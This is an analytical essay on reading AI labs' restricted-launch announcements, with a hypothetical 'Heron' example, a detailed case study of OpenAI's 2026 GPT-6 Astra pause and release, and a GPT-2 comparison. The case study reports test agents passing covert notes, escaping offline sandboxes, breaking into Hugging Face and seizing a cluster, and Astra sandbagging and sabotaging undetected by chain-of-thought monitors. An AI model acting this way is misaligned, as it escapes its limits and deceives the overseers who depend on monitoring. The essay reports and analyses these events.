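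The two explanations imply different delays for the next launch. Suppose Heron's board stops hearing the safety team's appeals, so the team loses its fallback. A similar model should then wait only 6 weeks if the original 8-week delay came from a bargain, but still 8 weeks if the chief executive chose it alone.

### What economists learned from couples

Economists face the same problem when they study families. The traditional "unitary" model treats a household as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. In the "collective" model, two people with different preferences reach an agreement in which neither could do better without the other doing worse. One week's shopping can't show which model is right, so economists look for events that change who has power at home without changing anyone's tastes or the total budget.

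In the late 1970s, Britain transferred a large child allowance to wives. Families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. A couple who pooled their money and had the same tastes would have had no reason to change what they bought.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the models on Canadian spending surveys. Couples' purchases broke the rules that a single decision-maker's purchases should follow when prices change, but those of people living alone did not. This comparison makes the result more convincing, because a faulty test would probably have found violations among people living alone too. The couples' purchases were consistent with the collective model.

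A similar test on a lab would require an event that changed a group's power but not the danger of the model. For example, a court might give an oversight board a veto, or a rival might start offering safety researchers double pay. If the lab's next launches became more cautious, it would seem more likely that they reflected a bargain between groups.

Events like these are often open to another reading. *Collective and Unitary Models* (Browning, Chiappori and Lechene, 2004) shows that if an outside factor changes only the relative power of a household's partners, and their power doesn't also depend on prices or total spending, the household behaves just like a single chooser whose tastes depend on that factor. When a lab appoints a forceful head of safety and its launches slow down, the newcomer may have won arguments or changed the chief executive's mind, or the chief executive may have made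 the appointment because of an earlier change of mind. A court-imposed veto is better evidence than an appointment, because the chief executive didn't choose it.

The collective model can be too flexible to test. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2005) proved in *The collective model of household consumption* that data on a couple can refute the model's general form only if they include at least three goods and three observations. With two weeks of shopping data, we can always suppose that one partner got everything in the first week and the other got everything in the second. Similarly, someone who has seen only two launches can suppose that the safety team won one and sales won the other.

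Their three-week example shows how a refutation works. Each week the couple spends $45, although at that week's prices they could have bought the other two weeks' baskets together for $43. If each partner liked one of those other baskets at least as much as that week's, they could have bought those baskets and had money left over, so that week's choice was wasteful. To avoid waste, every week's basket must therefore be at least one partner's favourite. Each partner can have only one favourite, so the couple's choice was wasteful in at least one of the three weeks.

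Labs don't publish how much a group loses by making a concession, so nobody can apply this test to them directly. But only a comparison of several launches under different conditions could show that the bargaining explanation is wrong, and until someone makes that comparison, fitting one announcement gives the explanation little support.

### Words for some, actions for others

On other explanations, the safety side may have got nothing beyond words. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations adopt policies and offices because outsiders expect to see them. Following these policies strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations decouple the two and keep the policies for show. They keep goals vague and avoid inspecting results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play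 down measures of achievement. Trustees and accrediting agencies usually go along with this and accept credentials at face value.

A lab could announce an extensive safety review of Heron and keep no record of whether the review changed anything. This need not be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that assuming good faith could encourage people to do their best in a difficult situation.

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with executives and outsiders to compare 17 multinational firms, some of which carried out their social-responsibility policies much more fully than others. All 17 mentioned social benefit in their mission statements and published ethical codes. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary commitments, and the one that had not was among the firms that did the most in practice. The public commitments revealed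 almost nothing about which firms acted on them. Internal practices were better signs, such as whether firms set measurable targets, judged managers by them, and changed how they made decisions and ran operations.

Crilly and colleagues also found that firms broke commitments for different reasons. Where outsiders could see little of what a firm did, managers deliberately chose whether to fake compliance, depending on how they saw the firm's interests. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, the result depended on how far managers agreed. If they disagreed, local units could end up "muddling through" with their own versions of the policy. A lab might break a safety pledge because its product teams understood it differently.

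A lab can even keep its promises without achieving what they were meant to achieve. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* reviews research on organisations that invest heavily in a goal and still fail to reach it. A lab that spent six weeks testing Heron for the wrong danger would be an example.

Nils Brunsson, who studied Swedish local governments, described a related pattern called organised hypocrisy. In Brunsson (1986), *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, an organisation under conflicting demands satisfies one group with talk, another with formal decisions and a third with what it produces. Before an election, one city's leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 building projects and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it second to last. Their budget for the following year left out the school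 and included four other projects. The city built only one of those four, a new town hall.

Organised hypocrisy can involve a real conflict. The city's voters wanted different things, and the city made a promise to many of them while putting up the building that others wanted. Nobody has to be personally dishonest, because the talk and the action may come from different departments. Brunsson expected talk in one direction to make it easier to act in the opposite one. If a lab works this way, it may use its strongest safety language when it makes its boldest release, and readers who judge the safety team's influence by that language will be misled.

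Critics of technology companies more often speak of ethics-washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, distinguishes this from "ethics suppression", in which reviewers and procedures exist but competitive pressure leaves them with little influence over decisions. A lab engaged in ethics-washing might write Heron's safety pledge without consulting any safety staff, whereas under ethics suppression the staff would have asked for a delay and been overruled.

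Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that ethics suppression could occur in all four. The evidence is thin for a claim about what happens inside companies. One researcher did all the coding from public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records. The selection criteria also required documented controversies or internal disputes, so the study can't show how common suppression is. Frimpong acknowledges that conflict was less visible at Microsoft but still treats the company as an example of the risk.

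Vague wording can serve a purpose without any plan to deceive. In 1984 Eric Eisenberg argued that "strategic ambiguity" helps organisations by promoting "unified diversity", which lets people with different goals support the same statement. He argued that it also makes change easier and protects people in privileged positions. If Heron's makers promise to release it "responsibly", readers who trust the lab see a commitment, those who distrust it see an evasion, and management stays free to decide later. Researchers disagree about how useful ambiguity is. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast research that treats it as an obstacle to collective action with research that treats it as a resource.

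### Marketing, chips and governments

A restriction may also be good publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard the company's warnings about its models as scare-mongering for marketing. The warnings may work as marketing without being made for that purpose, since a lab can sincerely fear its model and also enjoy the attention.

A lab that is short of chips has another reason to limit a launch. If Heron is expensive to run, releasing it to only a few partners lets the lab show what it can do without disappointing millions of subscribers or charging them a very high price. Officials may also have privately asked for the restriction, in which case the lab might present it as its own idea in the announcement.

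Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happens later:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Internal bargain | Terms change when a group gains or loses power |
| Single chooser | Terms follow the evidence about risk, even when staff change |
| Decoupling | The lab reports that reviews took place but not what they changed |
| Organised hypocrisy | Strong safety language accompanies bold releases |
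| Ethics-washing | No safety staff asked for the pledge, and it fades with press attention |
| Scarcity as marketing | Early access goes to users who will attract publicity |
| Limited computing capacity | Limits apply to harmless heavy use too, and ease when chips arrive |
| Government pressure | Rivals adopt similar terms at about the same time |
| Deliberate ambiguity | The wording is vague mainly where staff disagree |

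Several of these can be true of the same launch. A chip shortage might limit Heron to 200 customers, the safety team might choose which 200, and the marketing department might call them "pioneers".

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence for a bargain is strong if it would be surprising under the other explanations. Suppose a reader initially thinks a bargain and a single chooser are equally likely. If 80 percent of bargains and 60 percent of single choosers produce middle terms, seeing such terms raises the probability of a bargain only from 50 to 57 percent. Suppose instead that a memo surfaces in which the chief executive wrote, "I would launch today, but half the safety team would quit." If such a memo is ten times as likely to surface after a bargain as after a single chooser's decision, it raises the probability from 50 to 91 percent. These percentages are invented, but such a memo would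 be much stronger evidence than middle terms.

From strongest to weakest, the main kinds of evidence are:

1. Documents and testimony from before the decision. A dated memo can show what each group asked for, which the announcement can't. Testimony about that period is also valuable, though memories adjust to later events. Even a full set of requests leaves open whether the chief executive gave way to them or just took them as advice.
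2. Terms that track who joined or left. If restrictions shrink each time a senior safety researcher leaves and grow when one arrives, power is a plausible cause. The evidence is better when people leave for unrelated reasons, such as illness, than when they resign over the launch itself.
3. Restrictions lifted without new safety evidence. A careful single chooser would normally want a reason to lift them. Their removal therefore counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show whether the safety side lost influence, the chips arrived or the publicity had done its work.
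4. Pledges with no budget or owner. If nobody is responsible for keeping a promise, it may be only talk. But labs don't publish every budget, and a new programme may not have a manager yet.
5. Clauses that contradict each other. Two departments may have drafted them separately, as Cyert and March's theory would suggest. A tired editor can produce the same result.

A lab can usually give some reason for lifting a restriction, so the timing and the test results matter. When Anthropic opened a Mythos model to the public in June 2026, it said it was more confident in its safeguards. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. The filing date doesn't disprove the stated reason, and test results showing when the safeguards became good enough would be better evidence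 about the decision.

Combining weak pieces of evidence helps only if they are independent. Three newspaper stories about a quarrel count as one piece of evidence if all the reporters relied on the same source.

### Who talks to reporters

Because labs seldom release internal documents, most early evidence comes from leaks and former employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, which makes the worry hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. The article doesn't show how many of the sources' colleagues agree, or whether the worry has changed the terms of any launch.

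People who are happy with a decision have little reason to call a reporter. Imagine 40 launches, 10 of which caused a serious dispute. If insiders tell reporters about half of the disputed launches and one of the other 30, reporters will publish six accounts, five of them about disputes. A reader would conclude that most launches cause serious disputes, when only a quarter of these did.

Departing staff's accounts can be one-sided for other reasons too. Someone who lost an argument may remember it as more important than it was, and someone who left in March can't know why the lab changed its plans in May. Employees who own shares or fear dismissal, on the other hand, may keep quiet, so a launch without leaks may have been just as contentious as one with many.

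The setting also affects what people say. Brunsson found that some politicians in one Swedish town agreed to decisions in the town's government and then voted against them in the public council, because they thought the council was meant to display conflict. Public quarrels may therefore exaggerate a disagreement that people have already settled in private.

Official statements usually have the opposite bias, because companies prefer to present each decision as the work of one careful organisation. *模型太强而不敢发布”？* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the labs responded to the leaked concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, but that it might hold models back and had recently postponed training one. Either response could have come from a lab with an internal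 dispute or from a single cautious chief executive.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. If a researcher who resigned in protest says the chief executive had already planned the delay, the researcher has no obvious reason to invent this. An executive who admits under oath that a threat of resignations changed the date is similarly credible.

### Reading one announcement

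Suppose Heron's makers publish these 59 words on 21 February:

> Heron is available today to 200 hospitals and universities. Its network-probing tool will stay off until independent testers confirm that our safeguards hold. Everyone will get the full model on 14 March. We are committing $50 million to research on AI security, and we will always release models as fast as safety allows. Business customers can reserve capacity now.

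The lab has already switched off the tool most likely to worry its safety team, so it needs another reason to limit access to 200 institutions. The limit may be a concession to the team's fear of undiscovered flaws, or the lab may be short of chips. A careful chief executive could have set the limit for either reason, and a marketing department could have set it because hospitals sound good in an announcement.

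Switching off the tool is a more informative concession, because the lab may lose sales and any customer can check that the tool is off. But it is equally consistent with a bargain and with a decision by a single decision-maker. The lab hasn't named the testers or the standard they will apply, so the test could be easy.

The promise of the full model on 14 March conflicts with the condition on the tool, because if the testers find a serious flaw on 10 March, the lab must break one promise or the other. Two departments may have written a sentence each, or one optimistic executive may have written both and assumed the tests would be finished. The lab's actions on 14 March will be better evidence than the wording. If it enables the tool without a report from the testers, either the condition was weak from the start or the people defending it have lost influence.

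The $50 million has no recipient, deadline or manager. A reader could check a year later whether anyone outside the lab had received a grant. Until then, the pledge could be a sincere plan still in preparation, ethics-washing, or talk in Brunsson's sense.

The phrase "as fast as safety allows" is almost useless as evidence of a dispute between sales and the safety team, because a chief executive working alone might write it to please both.

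The invitation to reserve capacity gives the sales team something to sell on the first day. It is also the announcement's best clue that computing power is scarce, which strengthens the suspicion that a shortage of chips contributed to the limit of 200.

A planning document from January could settle some of this. If it showed that the product team had scheduled the full model for everyone on 21 February, and that the safety team had asked to keep the tool off until the summer, the terms would meet the definition of a compromise announcement. Showing that the two teams had bargained over those terms would still require evidence that the chief executive accepted terms he or she would not have chosen alone.

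## The pause and release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. Four weeks later the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, but limited its most advanced security abilities to a few testers. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published six statements on Astra and a related incident between 21 July and 3 September, and reporters saw some of the company's internal messages.

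### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. The agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were mostly supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave each other notes in a shared software library and to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the notes. Their staff repaired the library, and OpenAI resumed its security tests.

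The tests measured how well models could attack software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Over several days in July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

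Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company admitted responsibility two days later. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave a less flattering account in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

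OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because no person had told the agents to attack anyone. The company already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted stricter monitoring could now cite a real attack.

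### The August pause

OpenAI says Astra, a different model, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two main capability thresholds, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

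Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that pause was already over. A second pause had no end date: "Our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

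Announcing a pause after it has ended carries fairly little commercial risk, because customers and investors learn of the delay and its end together. The open-ended hold was a bigger concession, though it did not last long. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so holding them probably did little to delay the model customers were waiting for.

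OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for slowing down. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its September paper that it paused training after the incident to secure its training systems. The reason matters because a lab whose own models have taken over a research cluster has to repair the cluster for commercial reasons as well as for safety. To the extent that the two-week pause was for repairs, it gave safety staff time that commercial staff would have lost anyway. The longer hold and the delay to Astra's release are harder to explain as repairs.

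OpenAI admitted that the new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A lab with a fixed number of chips for both can therefore do about 17 percent less of the monitored work.

The monitoring also changed who could stop an experiment. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so an engineer on duty no longer has to win an argument about deadlines before stopping it.

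### Safeguards and their test results

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In one set of tests on recent, serious browser flaws, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built a working attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. Its main comparisons were with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model:

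| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems, in a test modelled on the July incident | 56% of tests | 0% of tests |

The refusal test used jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's training. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of them and Sol 41 percent, so the failure rate fell by about four-fifths. But attackers can try more than once, and if ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals about 59 percent of the time. The real figure could be lower because OpenAI also filters requests outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

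In the test modelled on the incident, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted a tempting way to cheat. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without its cyber safeguards, so Sol's rate is not a measure of what customers experienced.

Astra's result of zero attempts is encouraging but limited evidence. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Astra would also have made no attempts if it had recognised the trap. OpenAI had just trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the test probably resembled that training more closely than the next real incident will. The company warned that future incidents may look different.

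The release also weakened one safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

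This weakens the safeguard that OpenAI had just spent so much to expand, because monitoring a chain of thought is less useful if a model can leave out the important parts. Some of OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity instead of its words, which should help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, possibly by getting models to write out more of their reasoning, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

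All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The company had promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test Astra. METR, the testing nonprofit, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, separately investigated the alignment problems behind the July incident and published their own report. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI race, says OpenAI did not let the investigators examine a later event in which Astra and other agents took over a cluster of research servers. OpenAI's account of the incident includes agents taking control of a cluster on 19 July but does not name Astra among them. If Obsolete is right, OpenAI took a greater risk in releasing Astra than its statements suggest.

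### What each side got

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue scheme.

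| Issue | What caution gained | What the launch kept |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A two-week pause and a longer hold on the largest run | A restart of that run six days before the release |
| Timing | Extra weeks to build and test safeguards | A release in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Google and Meta |
| Security abilities | Only testers could use the most advanced ones at first | A planned route to more customers |
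| Monitoring | Coverage of all Astra's work with tools, with automatic stops | A broad release even though its reasoning was harder to monitor |
| Public statements | A Critical rating and an admission of the remaining risks | Brockman's description of Astra as a "generational leap" |

OpenAI warned customers that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API stops.

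The terms are close to the trade in the Heron example, where restricting a risky tool hurt sales less than delaying the whole product. OpenAI was building a security business, so the restriction could have cost it a lot of money. But companies that defend networks are among the most likely buyers, and OpenAI planned to admit them next, so restricting the abilities hurt sales less than removing them would have.

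OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but announced no original launch date to compare with 3 September, so nobody outside the company can say how much time the safety side gained. The pressure to finish must have been considerable, because OpenAI had trained Astra in its largest run to date, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

These terms count as a compromise announcement only if they also gave people with competing priorities less than they wanted. The evidence that they did comes from inside the company.

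### Accounts from inside OpenAI

The clearest evidence of conflict between careful monitoring and fast release comes from before the pause. The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the July incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the workers, who spoke anonymously, OpenAI added no security measures in response. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the report and calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

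If this account is accurate, one group asked for monitoring and another put the schedule first, as the multitask model predicts. In August OpenAI adopted much stricter monitoring at considerable expense. But the emails don't show what either group wanted for Astra's release, and the newspaper that saw some of the messages may not have seen the rest of the discussion.

A memo from OpenAI's management supports the part about deadlines. WIRED reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation of the safety teams. In the memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Chen gave this as a reason the demands on safety were growing. He in effect acknowledged the time pressure on safety staff, but did not say that they had objected to it.

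Poor communication may explain some of what went wrong. In August, WIRED examined why staff who knew about the agents' notes had apparently not told the executives responsible for security. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. Even if nobody wants to suppress a warning, it can fail to reach other teams because each is busy with its own part of a problem. But poor communication doesn't explain the New York Times account, in which the executives did receive a warning and rejected it.

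Several people with safety or ethics roles left that summer, including Heidecke; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Commercial leaders left too. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source saw the executive departures as an overdue removal of underperformers. The departures alone therefore don't show that safety staff resigned in protest. Andrew Freedman thought more researchers would have left without a pause, but he was judging from outside the company.

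Employees' support for slowing down is easier to measure. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by people across the industry, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. B360 Nepal reported more than 1,000 signatories. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom the company fired in the autumn. They credit Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing", the word that OpenAI then used in the title of its 18 August statement.

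The petition had signatures from 394 OpenAI employees, enough to get a chief executive's attention. It asked for a coordinated slowdown, which a researcher could support while opposing a pause by OpenAI alone. Signing it hardly challenged management, since Axios reported that the leading AI companies had also signed. The petition shows that many of OpenAI's employees favoured caution, but not how long they would have held back Astra.

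At a meeting with journalists on 24 July, Greg Brockman called the Hugging Face incident "indicative of just the moment that we're in". According to Fortune (2026), he added that it had highlighted how good OpenAI's models were at security work, and that defenders needed access to those abilities. A source told Axios that Brockman hoped his new leadership team would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. He had strong commercial reasons to want Astra released, but none of these statements shows that he opposed the pause.

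Employees had already had a dispute with Brockman in which they made him back down. According to Lovely, it began with a blog post on AI policy that a colleague previewed to staff on 1 June. The dispute apparently had nothing to do with Astra, but it is evidence that staff could influence him.

The three researchers fired by OpenAI wrote that until their dismissal they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to draw on outside experts. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and top executives, and understood that senior colleagues supported it. Because the three had every reason to describe OpenAI as hostile to safety, their more favourable account of the summer is fairly credible. It suggests that some of the company's leaders were on the safety side of the argument during the pause.

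In their letter, they also demanded, unsuccessfully, that OpenAI and its rivals stop making changes that would further reduce monitorability while safety depended on it. They made this demand after Astra's release, but one of them, Tomek Korbak, had already worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI knew about the problem when it released the model.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three for speaking about safety. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not abandoned its safety commitments. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals came a month after the release,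 so they can't have influenced Astra's terms.

### A bargain or one careful decision

People at OpenAI disagreed about how much testing should slow down for safety. It is much less certain that a bargain between them produced the terms of August and September, because the July incident both strengthened the safety side and gave everyone better evidence of danger.

Suppose Sam Altman alone set the terms. In the spring he thought a serious breakout unlikely and wanted fast tests. In July one happened, so he paid for monitoring and delayed Astra. By the end of August his staff had secured the systems and the new model had passed its tests, so he released it with the riskiest abilities restricted. Everything OpenAI published fits this account. Axios quoted Altman's explanation that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety.

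The bargaining explanation also fits. Before July, executives could turn down a request for monitoring with little consequence. Afterwards, a refusal might have led to resignations, leaks or action by the board's safety committee, so the safety side had a stronger fallback and won better terms. However, the controls became tighter even though Heidecke and Agarwal, two experienced advocates of caution, had left. That seems to count against a theory in which terms depend on the safety side's strength, unless their departures made the remaining researchers' threat to leave more believable.

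A third explanation is that OpenAI's own rules required the pause. Fortune reported that the safety framework had committed the company to pausing development at Critical. If so, the pause needed neither a bargain nor a new decision, but someone still had to decide when the rule applied. On 25 July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that outside experts thought the models behind the attack might already have reached the category that required a temporary halt. OpenAI invoked the threshold two weeks later, for a different model. The framework also didn't specify how long to wait or which customers should get Astra first.

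OpenAI did not say who made these choices in its August and September statements on Astra. In July, the company said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, but a briefing is weaker evidence of a bargain than an order from the committee would be.

The terms of the release probably meet the definition of a compromise announcement, since some executives cared about releasing models on time, some researchers cared about keeping them monitorable, and neither group got everything it wanted. The single-chooser explanation is still just as good an account of how OpenAI arrived at those terms. The most useful new evidence would be a record of what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in August. If the group asked for a longer delay or narrower access, and management granted part of the request, a bargain would become more likely.

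### Government pressure and the race with Anthropic

OpenAI also had its relationship with the government to consider. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That same week, the administration briefed selected companies on a new process for reviewing models before release, but left basic questions open, including how long a review would take. A lab in that position might delay a release to earn the administration's goodwill before the rules were final.

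Other officials applied pressure more openly. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, WIRED reported. Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). This pressure may explain why OpenAI described its measures publicly and in such detail. It explains the specific measures less well, because no official is known to have asked for a two-week pause or limits on security work.

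OpenAI's rival Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had prepared. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. This suggests that government pressure was not decisive in OpenAI's pause, since otherwise its rivals should have announced something similar.

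In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Yet in June, according to Axios, it called for a global pause. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic opposes only a unilateral pause, though both were also convenient for a company that was ahead.

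The difference between the labs may reflect what had happened to each of them. In three cases, Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies during tests, but a testing contractor had mistakenly given them internet access. OpenAI's models had broken through the barriers meant to keep them offline. Two careful chief executives with the same priorities could reasonably have drawn different conclusions from these events.

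Competition could have given OpenAI reasons both to hurry and to look careful. Obsolete argues that the company took reckless risks because it had fallen behind Anthropic, which would explain why it rushed tests in the spring and urgently needed to release Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) also describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. But a trailing lab can also gain from looking more careful than the leader, especially while trying to keep its researchers and preparing to sell shares. A short pause, followed by the release of a model that OpenAI said surpassed Anthropic's best, served both purposes.

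Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. Freedman told Axios that the length of OpenAI's effort would depend on market pressures and how hard it was to verify alignment inside the company. Nine days after Axios published his comment, OpenAI restarted its largest training run and credited its new safety requirements for the restart. The following week, all three of its main American rivals updated their leading models.

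## Other launches compared

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a dispute set the terms of GPT-6 Astra's release, but comparing several launches may reveal more than studying one. For each of the seven decisions below, made from 2019 to 2026, this section covers what the lab announced, what each side wanted as far as anyone knows, whether there is evidence of a dispute, and what happened to the terms afterwards.

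We know about these seven launches because somebody resigned or talked to a reporter, because outsiders noticed that something was missing, or because the lab wanted people to hear about its caution. They are therefore not a fair sample, and we can learn very little from counting how often each side won.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published a small version with about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full version in November. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) describes GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI did not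 release because it was too dangerous, but anyone could download the full version within nine months of the announcement.

OpenAI had no commercial product that depended on the model, so it lacked the usual commercial incentive to release it. Caution conflicted mainly with researchers' wish to publish their work and let others check it. Many outside researchers complained that OpenAI was frightening people for publicity.

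Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that the decision to hold back GPT-2 came out of a series of internal debates. Staff had agreed that even if it was slightly excessive, it would set a precedent for more dangerous research. If so, the people who wanted to publish may have been persuaded, rather than having struck a bargain they still thought was wrong to avoid a worse alternative.

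The later steps are easy to explain without a bargain. In August 2019 two students at Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported that people had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version already public. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. A cautious executive deciding alone would probably have released the rest too, since a copy was already in circulation and the last step added so little danger.

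### The open-weight model of 2025

Six years later OpenAI prepared another open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. OpenAI had aimed to release it in early summer 2025. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s open model is delayed* that on 10 June Sam Altman postponed it until later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time.

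About a month later Altman delayed the model again, this time with no new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said the first delay was to make the model better, but an outsider who knew only the dates might have attributed both delays to caution.

Time matters more for an open-weight model because restrictions hardly work. In the Heron example, the easiest concession was to switch off the tool for probing networks. A lab can do that when the model runs on its own servers, but people who have downloaded a model can retrain it to ignore its restrictions, and the lab can't take it back. A safety team worried about such a model has to ask for more testing, a weaker model or no release.

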